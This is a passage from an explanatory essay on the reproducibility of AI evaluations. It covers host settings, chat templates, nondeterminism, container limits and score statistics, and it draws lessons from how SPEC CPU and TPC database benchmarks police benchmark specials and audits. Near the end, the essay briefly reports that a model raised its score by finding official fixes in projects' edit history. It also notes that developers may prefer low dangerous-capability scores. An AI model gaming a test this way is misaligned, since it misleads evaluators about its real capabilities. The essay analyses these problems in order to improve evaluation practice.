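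Numerical precision is harder to judge. Hosts often store weights with fewer bits to save memory, a technique called quantization. *Forty Questions*, an audit from October 2026, covered 96 hosted versions of 13 open models. It lists declared precisions from 16 bits down to 4, and lists some as unstated. Low precision does not always mean that a host has degraded the model, because OpenAI released much of gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format. *DiFR* (2025) compared the output of public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with a 16-bit reference. Groq's output was close to the reference, while output from three other hosts diverged more. According to the paper, this divergence is evidence of a different configuration, not of a worse model.

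Safety results also depend on the serving software. Verma cites a survey that ran the same weights in five serving programs, with the same precision and hardware. One model's mathematics score varied by 16.6 points, and the success rate of jailbreaks by 8.9 points. Durner ran security evaluations of the smaller gpt-oss-20b on two combinations of graphics card and software, and the results sometimes differed by 10 points or more.

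### Tool calls and the chat template

Agents are especially vulnerable to such faults because they act through tool calls, which the model writes as structured text and the serving software has to parse. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, sends 4,000 test requests to each host and compares the responses with those of its own service. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports that in November 2025, between 72% and 100% of Kimi K2-0905's tool calls had a valid format, depending on the host. Groq's calls were all valid, but the model called tools in different situations than on Moonshot's service. Groq's similarity score was 69.5%, below Moonshot's threshold of 80%. Moonshot's service averages only about 84% when compared with itself, because the model's output is partly random.

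vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces the causes for one serving program. At first, K2-0905 on vLLM produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with almost 1,300 on Moonshot's service. The main fault was in the chat template, which turns a conversation into the single text that the model reads. For security reasons, vLLM dropped an argument that the template needed. The prompt then lacked the marker that opens the model's turn, and the model continued the user's text instead of replying. The template also mishandled empty messages and inserted stray code into the prompt. Finally, vLLM's parser discarded usable calls if their labels departed slightly from the expected format.

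Fixes to the template raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000, but 24% of attempted calls were still invalid, in part because the model sometimes called tools that were not listed in the request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the listed tools. About 72% of calls were valid on several hosts, close to the results for vLLM and a similar open-source program, so these hosts probably lacked such a component too.

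Moonshot's 100% therefore measures the weights and the Enforcer together. That is the right figure for someone who plans to use Moonshot's service, but it does not measure how reliably the model writes tool calls on its own.

Moonshot also traced many odd benchmark results to users' sampling settings. Its service now fixes temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 when the model reasons before answering, according to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. An evaluator who wants temperature 0 in that mode would have to use another host.

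### Why temperature 0 does not fix the output

Replies to the same prompt often differ even at temperature 0, when they should be identical. This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

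A model's reply can depend on how busy the server is. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums, which can change the rounding. If two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can swap them, and the model then builds the rest of the reply on a different token. Another common explanation for varying replies is that a chip's cores finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that this is not the main cause, since a server that processes exactly the same set of requests twice normally gives identical results.

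Thinking Machines, an AI company, prompted a large Qwen model with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The company then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard software handled 1,000 requests in 26 seconds, the first version of the fix in 55, and an improved version in 42. Evaluators can use this method only on servers they control, and a different chip or software version may still change the output.

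Identical replies also don't make a score more accurate, because they repeat the same lucky or unlucky result every time. Bjarnason and colleagues even found more variation between repeated evaluations of one model at temperature 0 (1.2%) than at temperature 0.6 (0.7%).

Some researchers still treat temperature 0 as enough to make decoding deterministic. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on tasks such as counting letters, using what they call "deterministic decoding (temperature 0)". They ran the models in at least three serving programs and at different precisions. They computed confidence intervals by resampling the questions, which does not separately measure how much a score would change if they ran the same questions again. That change may be small for one-word answers but larger where the models reasoned first.

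### Limits on the test machine

In an agent evaluation, the model's commands also run on a computer, usually inside a container, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processing power. For *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of these resources, keeping the model, scaffold and tasks the same. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than when each task was strictly limited to its recommended resources.

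Strict limits caused infrastructure errors on 5.8% of tasks, often because a brief spike in memory use shut down the container. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut the errors to 2.1%, but the change in score was small enough to be chance. Most of the score gain came from raising the limits further, which let agents use approaches that had been impossible. On one statistics task, some models began by installing several large software packages. Under strict limits, the container ran out of memory during installation, but a model that implemented the mathematics itself could still succeed.

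The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends setting both a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which the container shuts down. It also advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched.

Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the resources in version 4.0, and now gives agents eight hours per task. Its maintainers treat any change in resources as a new major version, so evaluators have to rerun their models.

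### How large a difference has to be

Even with every setting fixed, a score from a limited number of tasks is uncertain. For a success rate p measured with one run on each of n tasks, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 tasks and a score of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 4.9 points. If two models take separate sets of 100 tasks and both score near 60%, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 6.9 points. Their scores must differ by 1.96 times that, or about 14 points, for the difference to be significant at the 95% level.

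Giving both models the same tasks usually helps, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. Suppose model A solves 10 tasks that B fails, B solves 2 that A fails, and they get the same result on the other 88. A is 8 points ahead. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur only about 4% of the time, so the difference is significant. If the split were 24 to 16, A would still be 8 points ahead, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Larni and colleagues use McNemar's test for this kind of comparison.

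Repeated runs reduce the uncertainty only in part. The variance of single results, 0.24 in this example, has a component B from differences between tasks and a component W from inconsistent results on the same task. With k runs per task, the standard error is

SE = √((B + W/k)/n)

If B is 0.16 and W is 0.08, running each task five times instead of once reduces the standard error from 4.9 to 4.2 points. More runs could not reduce it below 4.0, because there are only 100 tasks.

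Real agent benchmarks have the same problem. *Terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* estimates that differences between the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 account for 50% to 80% of the variance. It finds no significant difference in 24 of 25 pairs of adjacent leaderboard entries. Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent would have made the confidence intervals half as wide as they should be.

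### Accuracy on the benchmark and beyond it

The right standard error also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's expected score on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its expected score on the wider population of similar questions.

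For benchmark accuracy, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty, so B drops out of the formula. In the example, the standard error is 2.8 points with one run per task and 1.3 points with five. For generalized accuracy, the standard errors are still 4.9 and 4.2 points. An evaluator checking whether a new host reproduces an old score needs the interval for benchmark accuracy, while one who wants to know whether a model can hack networks in general needs the interval for generalized accuracy.

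Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond and two other benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The researchers also fitted a statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. This narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions.

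The method can also show whether an evaluator needs more runs or more questions. The models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about logical arguments. Repeated runs would help more with the logic problems, because their results varied more from run to run, while adding questions would help more with the table problems, which differed more from one another.

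Generalized accuracy is meaningful only if the test questions represent the wider population of questions. Artificial Analysis deliberately favors harder questions when it compares hosts (*Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*). This makes differences between hosts easier to detect, but the scores do not estimate accuracy on ordinary questions.

### When to fix a setting and when to add runs

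More runs cannot correct a setting that is wrong in every run. A thousand extra runs on Azure in early August 2025 would have given a very precise score for medium effort, but it would have been labelled "high". Evaluators therefore need to exactly match and report the effort level, output limit, precision, chat template, tool-call parser and container limits. For variation from sampling or server load, they should repeat the runs and report an interval.

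Faulty settings often leave traces that can be found cheaply. An evaluator can count cut-off replies, failed requests and invalid tool calls, and compare a sample of answers with those from the developer's own service. The *Forty Questions* audit made 36,918 calls for checks like these, for $7.20 in total. If the counts look normal and two hosts differ by 3 points on 100 tasks, it is better to run the evaluation more times before searching for a bug.

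Evaluators testing an open-weight model for dangerous capabilities should use a host that matches a well-configured reference, or run the model on their own servers. An attacker can download the weights and run the model themselves, so a low score from a faulty host is weak evidence of low risk.

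## SPEC CPU: two sets of rules and a ban on benchmark-only tuning

A processor's score on a speed test also depends on software and settings that the tester chooses, so companies that sell processors have long had the same problem as AI evaluators. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a nonprofit founded in 1988, writes rules to deal with this. Its members include chip makers, server makers and universities. Its SPEC CPU benchmarks measure how fast a computer runs real programs, such as a chess engine, a Python interpreter and an ocean model. SPEC (2026) released the latest version, CPU 2026, in May, with 52 benchmarks in four suites.

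### Why the compiler counts

SPEC supplies the programs as source code so that they can run on many types of processor. The tester uses a program called a compiler to translate them into instructions for a particular chip, and sets the compiler's options, called flags, which control things like how far it may rearrange the code. Two testers with identical chips can therefore get different scores. This is deliberate, because SPEC intends the scores to reflect the memory and the compiler as well as the processor.

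For each program, SPEC's tools divide the time on an old reference machine by the time on the tested machine. If the reference machine took 37,556 seconds and the tested one takes 2,956, the program's score is 12.7. The overall score is the geometric mean of the program scores. If one of N programs becomes s times as fast, the overall score rises by a factor of

s^(1/N)

Doubling the speed of one program in a suite of 14 therefore adds about 5% to the overall score.

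A new compiler can easily have that much effect. In May 2026, the hardware site ServeTheHome compiled the CPU 2026 programs with an older and a newer version of LLVM, an open-source compiler, and ran both sets on the same three computers. The table shows results from its article *The Case For Compilers* for one suite of 14 programs. The last column applies the formula to the gain for one of them, sealcrypto, which searches encrypted data.

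| Maker of the chip | Rise in overall score | Rise in sealcrypto's score | Overall rise from sealcrypto alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 4.0% | 63% | 3.6% |
| AMD | 5.0% | 90% | 4.7% |
| NVIDIA | 6.5% | 129% | 6.1% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from a single program, and ServeTheHome could not tell which change in the compiler had caused it.

### Base, peak and estimates

A tester could compile the programs in many ways, from no optimization to separate tuning for each program, but SPEC allows only two. For the base score, the tester must use the same compiler and the same flags, in the same order, for all programs in a suite that share a programming language. The committee approves a few exceptions for programs that would not otherwise work. The base score represents the performance available to someone who cares about speed but doesn't want to tune individual programs.

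For the peak score, the tester may choose different compiler flags for each program. The tester may also use feedback-directed optimization, which means running a compiled program on practice data and then recompiling it using a profile of that run.

SPEC requires a base score but not a peak score. On its website, SPEC publishes a peak score only together with the base score, and a company that publishes a peak score elsewhere must supply the base score on request. Some testers skip the peak score. For example, in a July 2026 result for a 24-core Intel server chip, SPEC (2026) lists a base score of 134 and "Not Run" for the peak score.

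The tester either runs every program three times and reports the median time, or runs it twice and reports the slower time. Testers cannot report the fastest run, so luck is less likely to raise a score than it was on Arena, where developers could publish the best of many results. All the runs must happen in one session, which stops testers from combining the best results from different days. A tester could still repeat the whole session and publish the best one, but the gain would usually be small. In the results for an xFusion server (SPEC, 2022), the three runs of each program differ by less than 3%.

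Testers must describe every condition that affects performance, in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the score. They publish their configuration file and any settings that differ from the default, and a SPEC tool automatically records many details of the machine. The requirement covers even settings the tester doesn't know about. SPEC gives the example of a company whose standard installation script makes 351 changes to a computer, 34 of which nobody remembers. Seventeen of the changes affect performance, including four of the forgotten ones, and the tester must document all 17.

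Customers must also be able to obtain every component. A tester may publish a result for a system that has not shipped, but all its parts must become generally available within three months. A tester who learns that the finished system will be more than 1.75% slower overall must publish a new result, and the old one no longer complies with the rules.

Anyone who publishes a number that does not meet these rules has to call it an estimate. SPEC allows estimates because chip companies need them during the years it takes to design a product, and because academics often work with prototypes. But "est." or "estimated" must appear next to each number, not just in a footnote. ServeTheHome called its compiler results estimates, but only in a general note above its table. SPEC also lets a company estimate a peak score without giving a base score, which is an obvious gap in the rule.

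### Review by competitors

SPEC's rules depend on the tester being honest, because "SPEC CPU does not employ an independent auditor process". The TPC, which runs database benchmarks, requires an independent audit before publication, but SPEC relies on peer review. The committee includes AMD, Arm, Intel and NVIDIA, so a company's results are reviewed by competitors who have the expertise and the motive to find faults.

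Companies can avoid this review by publishing results elsewhere. Any SPEC member may then request the raw files, which the company must provide within 10 working days, and the files become public. In SPEC's example, a company advertises a score of 1000, and a competitor learns from the files that the machine used 50 chips. The competitor may then point out that its own machine scores 999 with 25 chips.

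### The Intel case

In early 2024, SPEC added a note to more than 2,600 results for the previous version, CPU 2017, mostly from servers with Intel's fourth-generation Xeon chips. SPEC had ruled that Intel's compiler sped up one program, xalancbmk, by using "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset", and said it would no longer publish results that used this optimization. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) was an early report of the notes. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* gives the affected compiler versions as 2022.0 to 2023.0.

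Intel replied that it respected the decision and was "focused on delivering real world workload performance for our customers", as quoted in TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*. In the statement, Intel neither explained the optimization nor disputed SPEC's description of it.

The technology site Phoronix estimated that the optimization could raise the overall score by 9% in the suite that times single tasks, and by about 4% in the suite that runs many copies of each program at once. Each suite had ten programs, so by the formula above, xalancbmk would have to run about 2.4 times as fast to produce the 9% gain and about 1.5 times as fast to produce the 4% gain.

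ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* supports the claim that the effect was limited to one program. It compares a marked result with an unmarked one from a server with newer, faster Intel chips and a newer compiler. The newer server scored higher on nine of the ten programs and lower only on xalancbmk. The two servers came from different makers, but that is unlikely to explain a lower score on just one program.

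The xFusion result is one of those that SPEC marked. The base rules did not prevent the problem because the optimization was inside the compiler and took effect on one program without a special flag. xFusion published only a base score, used the same flags for all programs in each language, and disclosed every flag. Readers still could not have found the optimization in the configuration, and xFusion may not have known about it either. Intel's competitors did not catch it in peer review before publication. SPEC published the result in January 2023 and added the note about a year later, after Intel had removed the optimization from newer versions of the compiler.

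SPEC left the marked results in its database "for historical reference" and did not correct the scores, although news reports called them invalidated. SPEC also publishes each program's score, so readers can make their own correction. The xFusion server's overall score is 961. The geometric mean of the nine scores other than xalancbmk's is about 900, which readers can compare with the same nine-program mean for another server. AI evaluators who publish results for each task let readers do the same if some tasks later prove faulty.

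### How SPEC now defines a benchmark special

SPEC based its ruling on a fairly vague rule. In the CPU 2017 rules, SPEC (2020) required optimizations to benefit a wider class of programs than the benchmarks, but conceded that it was "sometimes hard to draw an exact line" and gave no test for doing so.

The CPU 2026 rules define a benchmark special as a way of gaining speed that is "artificially or narrowly tuned to a SPEC benchmark" and has no reasonable use in real programs that others wrote independently. The rules also include tests for identifying such methods, which SPEC bans from both base and peak scores.

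Test A gives grounds for calling a method a special if the method recognizes a benchmark by its name or some other SPEC-specific detail, if the compiler contains parts of the benchmark's code or data, or if the method depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark. Testers may still try many combinations of flags and keep the best.

A method passes Test B if it speeds up at least part of one independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with the method switched on and off. Passing is grounds for clearing the method. For example, if the method cuts the median time from 200 seconds to 196, the program is 2.0% faster and the method passes. A cut to 197 seconds is a gain of only 1.5%, which is not enough.

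A method is a special if it meets test A but not test B, and is not a special if it meets B but not A. If it meets both or neither, SPEC weighs less clear-cut evidence, listed as tests C and D. One sign of a special is that it works only under conditions too specific for any real program to meet. Signs that a method is not a special include an effect on very different pieces of code, or acceptance into an open-source compiler with a wide community of contributors. SPEC must be able to inspect any program a company offers as evidence, and the company may not alter a program to resemble a benchmark.

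Intel's optimization, as SPEC described it, would meet test A because it relied on advance knowledge of the benchmark. Under the new rules, Intel would have had to find a real program that also benefited, and even then the committee would have had to weigh the other evidence. But test B is easy to satisfy, because one program is enough and a company could try hundreds until it found one that ran 2% faster.

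SPEC also tried to make the programs themselves harder to exploit. According to *SPEC CPU* (Madhav, Lee and colleagues, 2026), more of the programs now run on several inputs, so a trick that suits one input gains less. The committee also avoided programs that spend most of their time in a few functions, which was one reason it rejected llama.cpp, a program for running language models. After the committee made it portable, llama.cpp spent 95% of its time in one loop.

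Madhav and colleagues add that including more programs in the suites reduces the gain from tuning to any one of them. The reduction is modest, since doubling the speed of one program raises the overall score by 7% in a suite of ten and 5% in a suite of 14. One program can still dominate the change in a score, as sealcrypto shows.

SPEC retired CPU 2017 on November 17, 2026, and no longer publishes results for it. Companies may still publish CPU 2017 results elsewhere if they disclose that the suite is retired. SPEC offers no formula for converting old scores into new ones, because the programs, data and rules have all changed.

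### A standard score beside a best-effort score

AI evaluators could report two scores that differ in the whole configuration, not just the scaffold. The standard score would use the same scaffold, reasoning effort and token budget for all models and tasks. The best-effort score would use the strongest configuration the evaluator could find.

SPEC's most useful rule is that the standard score is compulsory. AI companies often publish only something closer to a peak score. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave the highest score at any effort level. A rule like SPEC's would have required OpenAI to also report scores at one stated effort level for all the benchmarks.

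SPEC's rules on unreleased products would also have helped with o3 and Llama 4. OpenAI released o3 nearly four months after announcing it, and the released model scored much lower at the settings it offered. Either fact would have made the December scores non-compliant unless OpenAI had labelled them as estimates, which would have been easy. Meta would also have had to label the score of 1417 for its experimental version of Maverick, because people could download only a different version.

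A fixed configuration would not reveal tuning inside the model, just as the base rules did not reveal what Intel's compiler did. OpenAI trained the December version of o3 on public ARC puzzles, and no choice of scaffold or token budget would have shown this. SPEC can switch off a compiler optimization to see how much it helped. Outsiders cannot do this with a model's training, but they can give the model new tasks of the same kind. Evaluators can apply test B almost directly to a scaffold by switching a feature on and off and measuring the effect on unrelated tasks. The scaffold that stronger models wrote for GPT-5.4-mini would be a good candidate.

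The threshold would have to be higher for AI evaluations, though. SPEC can detect small gains because every machine does identical work. To keep the work identical with llama.cpp, the committee had to record the model's tokens in advance and feed them back during the test. An AI evaluator cannot do that, because the evaluator wants to find out which tokens the model will choose.

Take the earlier example of 100 tasks, a score of 60% and a variance of 0.08 between runs of the same task. With ten runs per task with the feature and ten without, the margin of error on the difference is

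1.96 × √(2 × 0.08/(100 × 10)) ≈ 2.5 points

A 1.75% improvement on a score of 60% is about one percentage point. The evaluator would need more than five times as many runs to reduce the margin of error to one point.

### Dangerous capabilities and hosted models

SPEC requires the base score and the slower of two runs because buyers need protection from scores that are too high. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a score that is too low is usually the more serious error, because an attacker may tune the scaffold to the target and needs only one run to succeed. For these tests, the best-effort score should be the compulsory one. Competitors would be less useful as reviewers if they looked only for inflated scores, since a developer may prefer a low score that lets it release a model sooner.

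The ban on narrow tuning needs to change too. A scaffold that works against only one kind of industrial control system would be a real threat wherever such systems are in use, even though it might look like tuning for a benchmark. Evaluators should instead exclude gains that depend on the test itself, such as those GPT-5.6 Sol made by finding official fixes in the edit history of software projects.

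SPEC's requirement that customers can obtain every component works well for machines they can buy and keep. But a company can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-5 models in ChatGPT. Open-weight models fit this requirement better, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can repeat the test years later.

Some of the most informative safety tests also use versions that the public can never obtain, such as the GPT-6.2 Astra variant without biological safeguards that SecureBio tested. A strict availability rule would exclude these results or count them only as estimates, even though they may be the best evidence of what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Evaluators should publish them and state who had access to the tested version. They should also keep the transcripts, because nobody can rerun a test once the model is gone.

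## TPC: independent audits before publication

SPEC relies on competitors to check results. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), a nonprofit whose members sell databases and servers, did the same at first, but since 1993 it has required an independent auditor to approve each result before a company may publish it. The council adopted this rule after several milder ones failed to stop misleading results.

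### DebitCredit

In the early 1980s, businesses began to let clerks and customers update central databases directly, for example at cash machines. Vendors advertised their systems' speed using a test called TP1, which gave inflated figures because it left out the network and the people at the terminals. *A Measure of Transaction Processing Power* (1985), which the computer scientist Jim Gray published under the name "Anon et al.", defined a stricter test called DebitCredit.

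Each DebitCredit transaction records a deposit or withdrawal by updating the records of the customer, the bank teller and the branch, and adding a line to a history file. The score is the number of transactions per second, and 95% of them must finish within one second. The required database grew with the claimed score, from 10 million accounts for 100 transactions per second to 100 million for 1,000, so vendors couldn't shrink it until it fitted in memory. Gray also wanted vendors to publish the cost of all the hardware and software, with five years of maintenance.

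Nobody enforced the test's requirements. Shanley (1998) writes in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* that vendors often dropped key requirements and advertised the results anyway. DeWitt and Levine recall in *Not just correct, but correct and fast* that customers who repeated the test never matched the vendors' speeds. Customers also had little chance to publish their own figures, because every major database vendor except IBM had added a ban on benchmarking to its license.

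Gray's employer, Tandem Computers, ran DebitCredit in 1987 and reached 208 transactions per second. It released a full disclosure report and hired an independent auditor, two practices that the TPC credits to Gray. The TPC adopted the disclosure report with its first benchmark but did not require an audit until 1993.

### Disclosure, challenges and advertising rules

The industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the TPC in August 1988. Its first benchmark, TPC-A, came out in November 1989 and was a version of DebitCredit with a looser time limit and added tests of whether the database kept its data intact. Companies had to publish all their test data in a full disclosure report and give the whole system's price per transaction per second. For example, Silicon Graphics (1994) reported the speed of a server running Oracle's database and its five-year cost per transaction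 per second.

Competitors read these reports and began to complain as soon as the first results appeared in July 1990, but the council had no procedure for settling disputes. During 1990 and 1991, it assigned its Technical Advisory Board to investigate challenges, which anyone may bring. The board makes a recommendation, the full council votes, and a result that seriously breaks the rules is removed from the official list.

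By then, companies were running advertisements that misled buyers about results that had passed review. In June 1991, the council adopted rules requiring advertisements to be accurate and reasonably complete, and it has since enforced them with retraction orders and fines. Shanley writes that the rules stopped blatant abuses, such as claiming a TPC result that did not exist, but concedes that many journalists and users wanted the council to go further.

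### The Oracle dispute

In April 1993, the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option called discrete transactions to its database solely to raise TPC-A scores. The option holds all changes until the end of a transaction, then applies them together. According to the trade news site Tech Monitor, the firm said this bypassed many data protection features and kept just enough to run TPC-A. Standish believed very few customers could use the option in real applications.

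*Re: TPC-A and -B Benchmarks* (Sargent, 1993), a post in an online discussion, quoted Oracle's documentation, which recommended the option only for transactions that change a few blocks of storage, change each block once, and avoid data that long-running queries are likely to need. The short TPC-A transaction fits this description well, but withdrawals at a bank that runs long reports on its accounts at the same time probably would not.

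Oracle replied that it had followed the specification, which did not mention benchmark specials. The rules required commercially available software, and the option was part of a product on sale. Shanley grants that this defense had some merit. The option's restrictions were also public. Eight months before the Standish report, a user had asked in *Oracle TPC Benchmarks and "discrete transactions"* (1992) whether real applications could work within them. The council had the information it needed to judge the option, but the specification gave it no rule for doing so.

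In September 1993, the council banned methods that mainly serve to raise TPC results "without any corresponding applicability to real-world applications and environments". The ban took effect for TPC-A in June 1994. Oracle chose not to test its option against the new rule and withdrew all its results by October. The council never ruled on whether the option was a benchmark special.

The TPC's (2010) rules for a later benchmark, TPC-C, list eight questions for identifying a benchmark special. They include whether the vendor documents and supports the method, whether restrictions limit its use outside the benchmark, and whether customers are using it. The council needs only a "clear preponderance" of evidence. Oracle had documented its option, but the restrictions on the option would have counted against it, and the decision would have depended heavily on how many customers used it. SPEC's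 later tests are more precise, but finding a single program that benefits is easier than finding a significant number of real users.

### Approval before publication

In late 1993, the council also decided to certify auditors, who must approve every result before a company submits or publicizes it. Until then, the council could remove a bad result and fine the company, but only after the company had advertised it. By that time, the result had already hurt competitors and the council's credibility.

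Audits alone would not have prevented the Oracle dispute, because an auditor can only check a result against the rules, and no rule yet prohibited specials. Many companies had followed the council's recommendation to hire an auditor, and Tech Monitor described the disputed results as "recently audited".

According to *Database benchmarks* (Szárnyas, 2026), the company that wants a TPC result, known as the sponsor, commissions the auditor, runs the test and writes the disclosure report. The auditor then validates the results and can repeat runs or add checks. For TPC-H, a data analysis benchmark, the names of tables and columns can be replaced with random strings so that a database cannot match a query to a plan prepared in advance. Under the TPC-C checklist, the auditor also confirms that the input data are random and that processors listed as disabled did not contribute.

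An auditor must not earn anything from the result beyond the audit fee, and must not have advised the sponsor on performance for the same benchmark. The auditor's letter of approval is public, but a detailed report is optional. An old TPC list names four auditors at two firms, including Tom Sawyer, who had helped launch the council, and François Raab, the technical editor of TPC-C. They knew the benchmarks very well, but such a small group probably relied on repeat business from the companies it checked.

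Shanley, writing for the council, calls the audits very effective. DeWitt and Levine wrote in 2008 that rumors of benchmark specials were still common. None of them says how many results auditors rejected, so it is hard to tell how much cheating the audits prevented.

### How much of a rising score is learning the test

The top TPC-A score rose from 33 to 3,692 transactions per second in about five years, a factor of 111. Shanley says real-world performance improved far less and gives four reasons for the rise. Companies had hardly optimized the first test, which they ran for bragging rights. Hardware and software did get faster. Vendors fixed performance bugs that the benchmark had exposed. They also learned from one another how best to run the test.

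Shanley does not estimate how much each reason contributed, but the published prices show that system size also mattered. Multiplying a system's speed by its price per transaction per second gives its total price.

| | First TPC-A result | Highest TPC-A result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions per second | 33 | 3,692 | 111 times as many |
| Price per transaction per second | $25,500 | $4,873 | about one-fifth |
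| Price of the whole system | $0.84 million | $18.0 million | 21 times as much |

The top system cost 21 times as much as the first, so performance per dollar improved only about fivefold. Even that figure includes whatever the vendors gained from learning the test.

Results on TPC-C, which has five types of transaction instead of one, suggest that a high TPC-A score did not always carry over to more varied work. In *TPC-C*, Raab compares computers that had run both benchmarks by early 1993. An IBM RS/6000 was 71% faster than a Hewlett-Packard machine on TPC-A but 12% slower on TPC-C. This does not prove that IBM tuned its system to TPC-A, because the two tests stress different parts of a computer. But Raab reports that engineers later optimized for TPC-C itself once they had run out of easy improvements, and thinks TPC-A became obsolete because of the same shift.

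AI evaluators can measure part of this effect by rerunning an old model with current methods. Suppose a model scored 30% last year and scores 45% in this year's scaffold, while a new model scores 70% in the same scaffold. Of the 40-point rise in the top score, 15 points came from the scaffold and 25 from the new model. The split is only approximate if the scaffold suits one model better than the other, and the evaluator can't calculate it if the company has withdrawn the old model.

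### Gaming the price

The TPC requires every mention of a TPC-C result to include the speed, the price per unit of speed and the date customers can buy the system. The price must be for the system the sponsor tested. A sponsor can still raise its score by using more hardware, but readers can see how much that adds to the price.

Vendors soon found ways to lower the stated price. They all priced the cheapest terminal on the market, and in 1995 the council removed terminals from the calculation. *New TPC Benchmarks Are on the Horizon* (Morgan, 2004) reports that some vendors applied discounts of 40% to 50% that ordinary customers could rarely get. The council had already prohibited individually negotiated discounts, according to a price sheet for Sun Microsystems' *Sun Starfire Enterprise 10000 using Oracle8i* (1999), but vendors could present large discounts as standard policy. In 2004, the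 council's members agreed to show the discount on each component and to use the price for a single purchase.

The pricing rules now run to 68 pages and require three years of costs, a requirement that Szárnyas says works poorly for cloud services. In 2023, the council added rules for cloud charges that accrue only while a customer uses the resources, according to TPC's *Newsletter Issue 3* (2023). Huppler had already argued in *Price and the TPC* (2011) that the price figure had become less useful, partly because hardware and software made up a smaller share of the cost of owning a system.

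### The cost of audited results and their decline

Shanley writes that companies spent hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, running TPC benchmarks. The audit fee is only part of that total. Audits can also take months. At the Linked Data Benchmark Council, a similar body for graph databases, they usually take three to four, according to Szárnyas. One reason is that some sponsors arrive without having read the specification properly or implemented all of the benchmark.

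TPC-C had 143 official results in January 1998. On April 17, 2026, the TPC listed four current results. The 2026 list leaves out withdrawn and historical results, so the two counts are not fully comparable, but few companies now seem to publish new results. Three of the four systems are priced in Korean won, and the fastest is priced in Chinese yuan. The TPC considers it invalid to compare prices in different currencies, so readers cannot compare the fastest system with the other three on price.

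The cost of audits may have contributed to the decline, but the benchmarks also aged. Van Renen, Horn and colleagues found in *Why TPC Is Not Enough* that two of the council's data-analysis benchmarks do not reflect how customers use Amazon's cloud database. The council once took about two years to define a new benchmark but more recently took about eight, according to *Analysis of Benchmark Development Times in the Transaction Processing Performance Council* (Poess, 2021).

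Some newer tests don't use an outside auditor. BigDATAwire explains that the TPC's "express" benchmarks are downloadable programs with built-in checks. ClickBench, maintained by the database company ClickHouse, takes less than 20 minutes on a fast system and covers more than 75 databases and related tools. Companies can run it with few restrictions, so they get results quickly but with less of the control that the TPC was set up to provide.

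### Price and audits for AI evaluations

Under a price rule, OpenAI would have had to state o3's cost per puzzle beside its top ARC-AGI-1 score. But AI companies set their own prices and can discount them, as server makers did, so a report should also give token counts and the date of the prices.

GPT-6 Astra's higher score on ARC-AGI-3 came from a different scaffold than its lower score, and it was also cheaper. A reader who saw only the scores and prices could not have known that the scaffolds differed, so reporting the prices would not have cleared up the confusion over the two scores.

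In a test of dangerous capabilities, a low cost per success is worrying because more attackers can afford it. A developer that wants to release a model might therefore prefer to report a high cost. An auditor could guard against this by calculating the cost from the token logs and the prices available to an attacker.

Audits before release are harder to transfer to AI. Outside evaluators sometimes get less than a week with a new model, so a three-month audit would delay releases or arrive too late. The TPC lets an auditor skip most checks if a new result uses the same hardware and software as an audited one. This would rarely help with AI, since a new checkpoint is a new product, and SecureBio's results show that even a change of safeguards can alter the outcome. A narrower audit could fit into a week by checking that the logs match the stated configuration, that the tested checkpoint is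 the one going on sale, and that the report includes every run. Evaluators whom AI companies have placed in their offices could start these checks before a model is finished.

The auditor could also repeat a sample of runs. Szárnyas notes that databases suit benchmarking partly because their results are mostly deterministic. AI evaluation results often vary between runs, so a repeat score a few points lower would be weak evidence of a false report.

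TPC auditors do not need to check whether a sponsor tried hard enough, because the sponsor wants the highest score it can get. An auditor of a dangerous-capability test would have to check the evaluator's effort, and look for low token limits, broken tools and refusals that the evaluator counted as failures.

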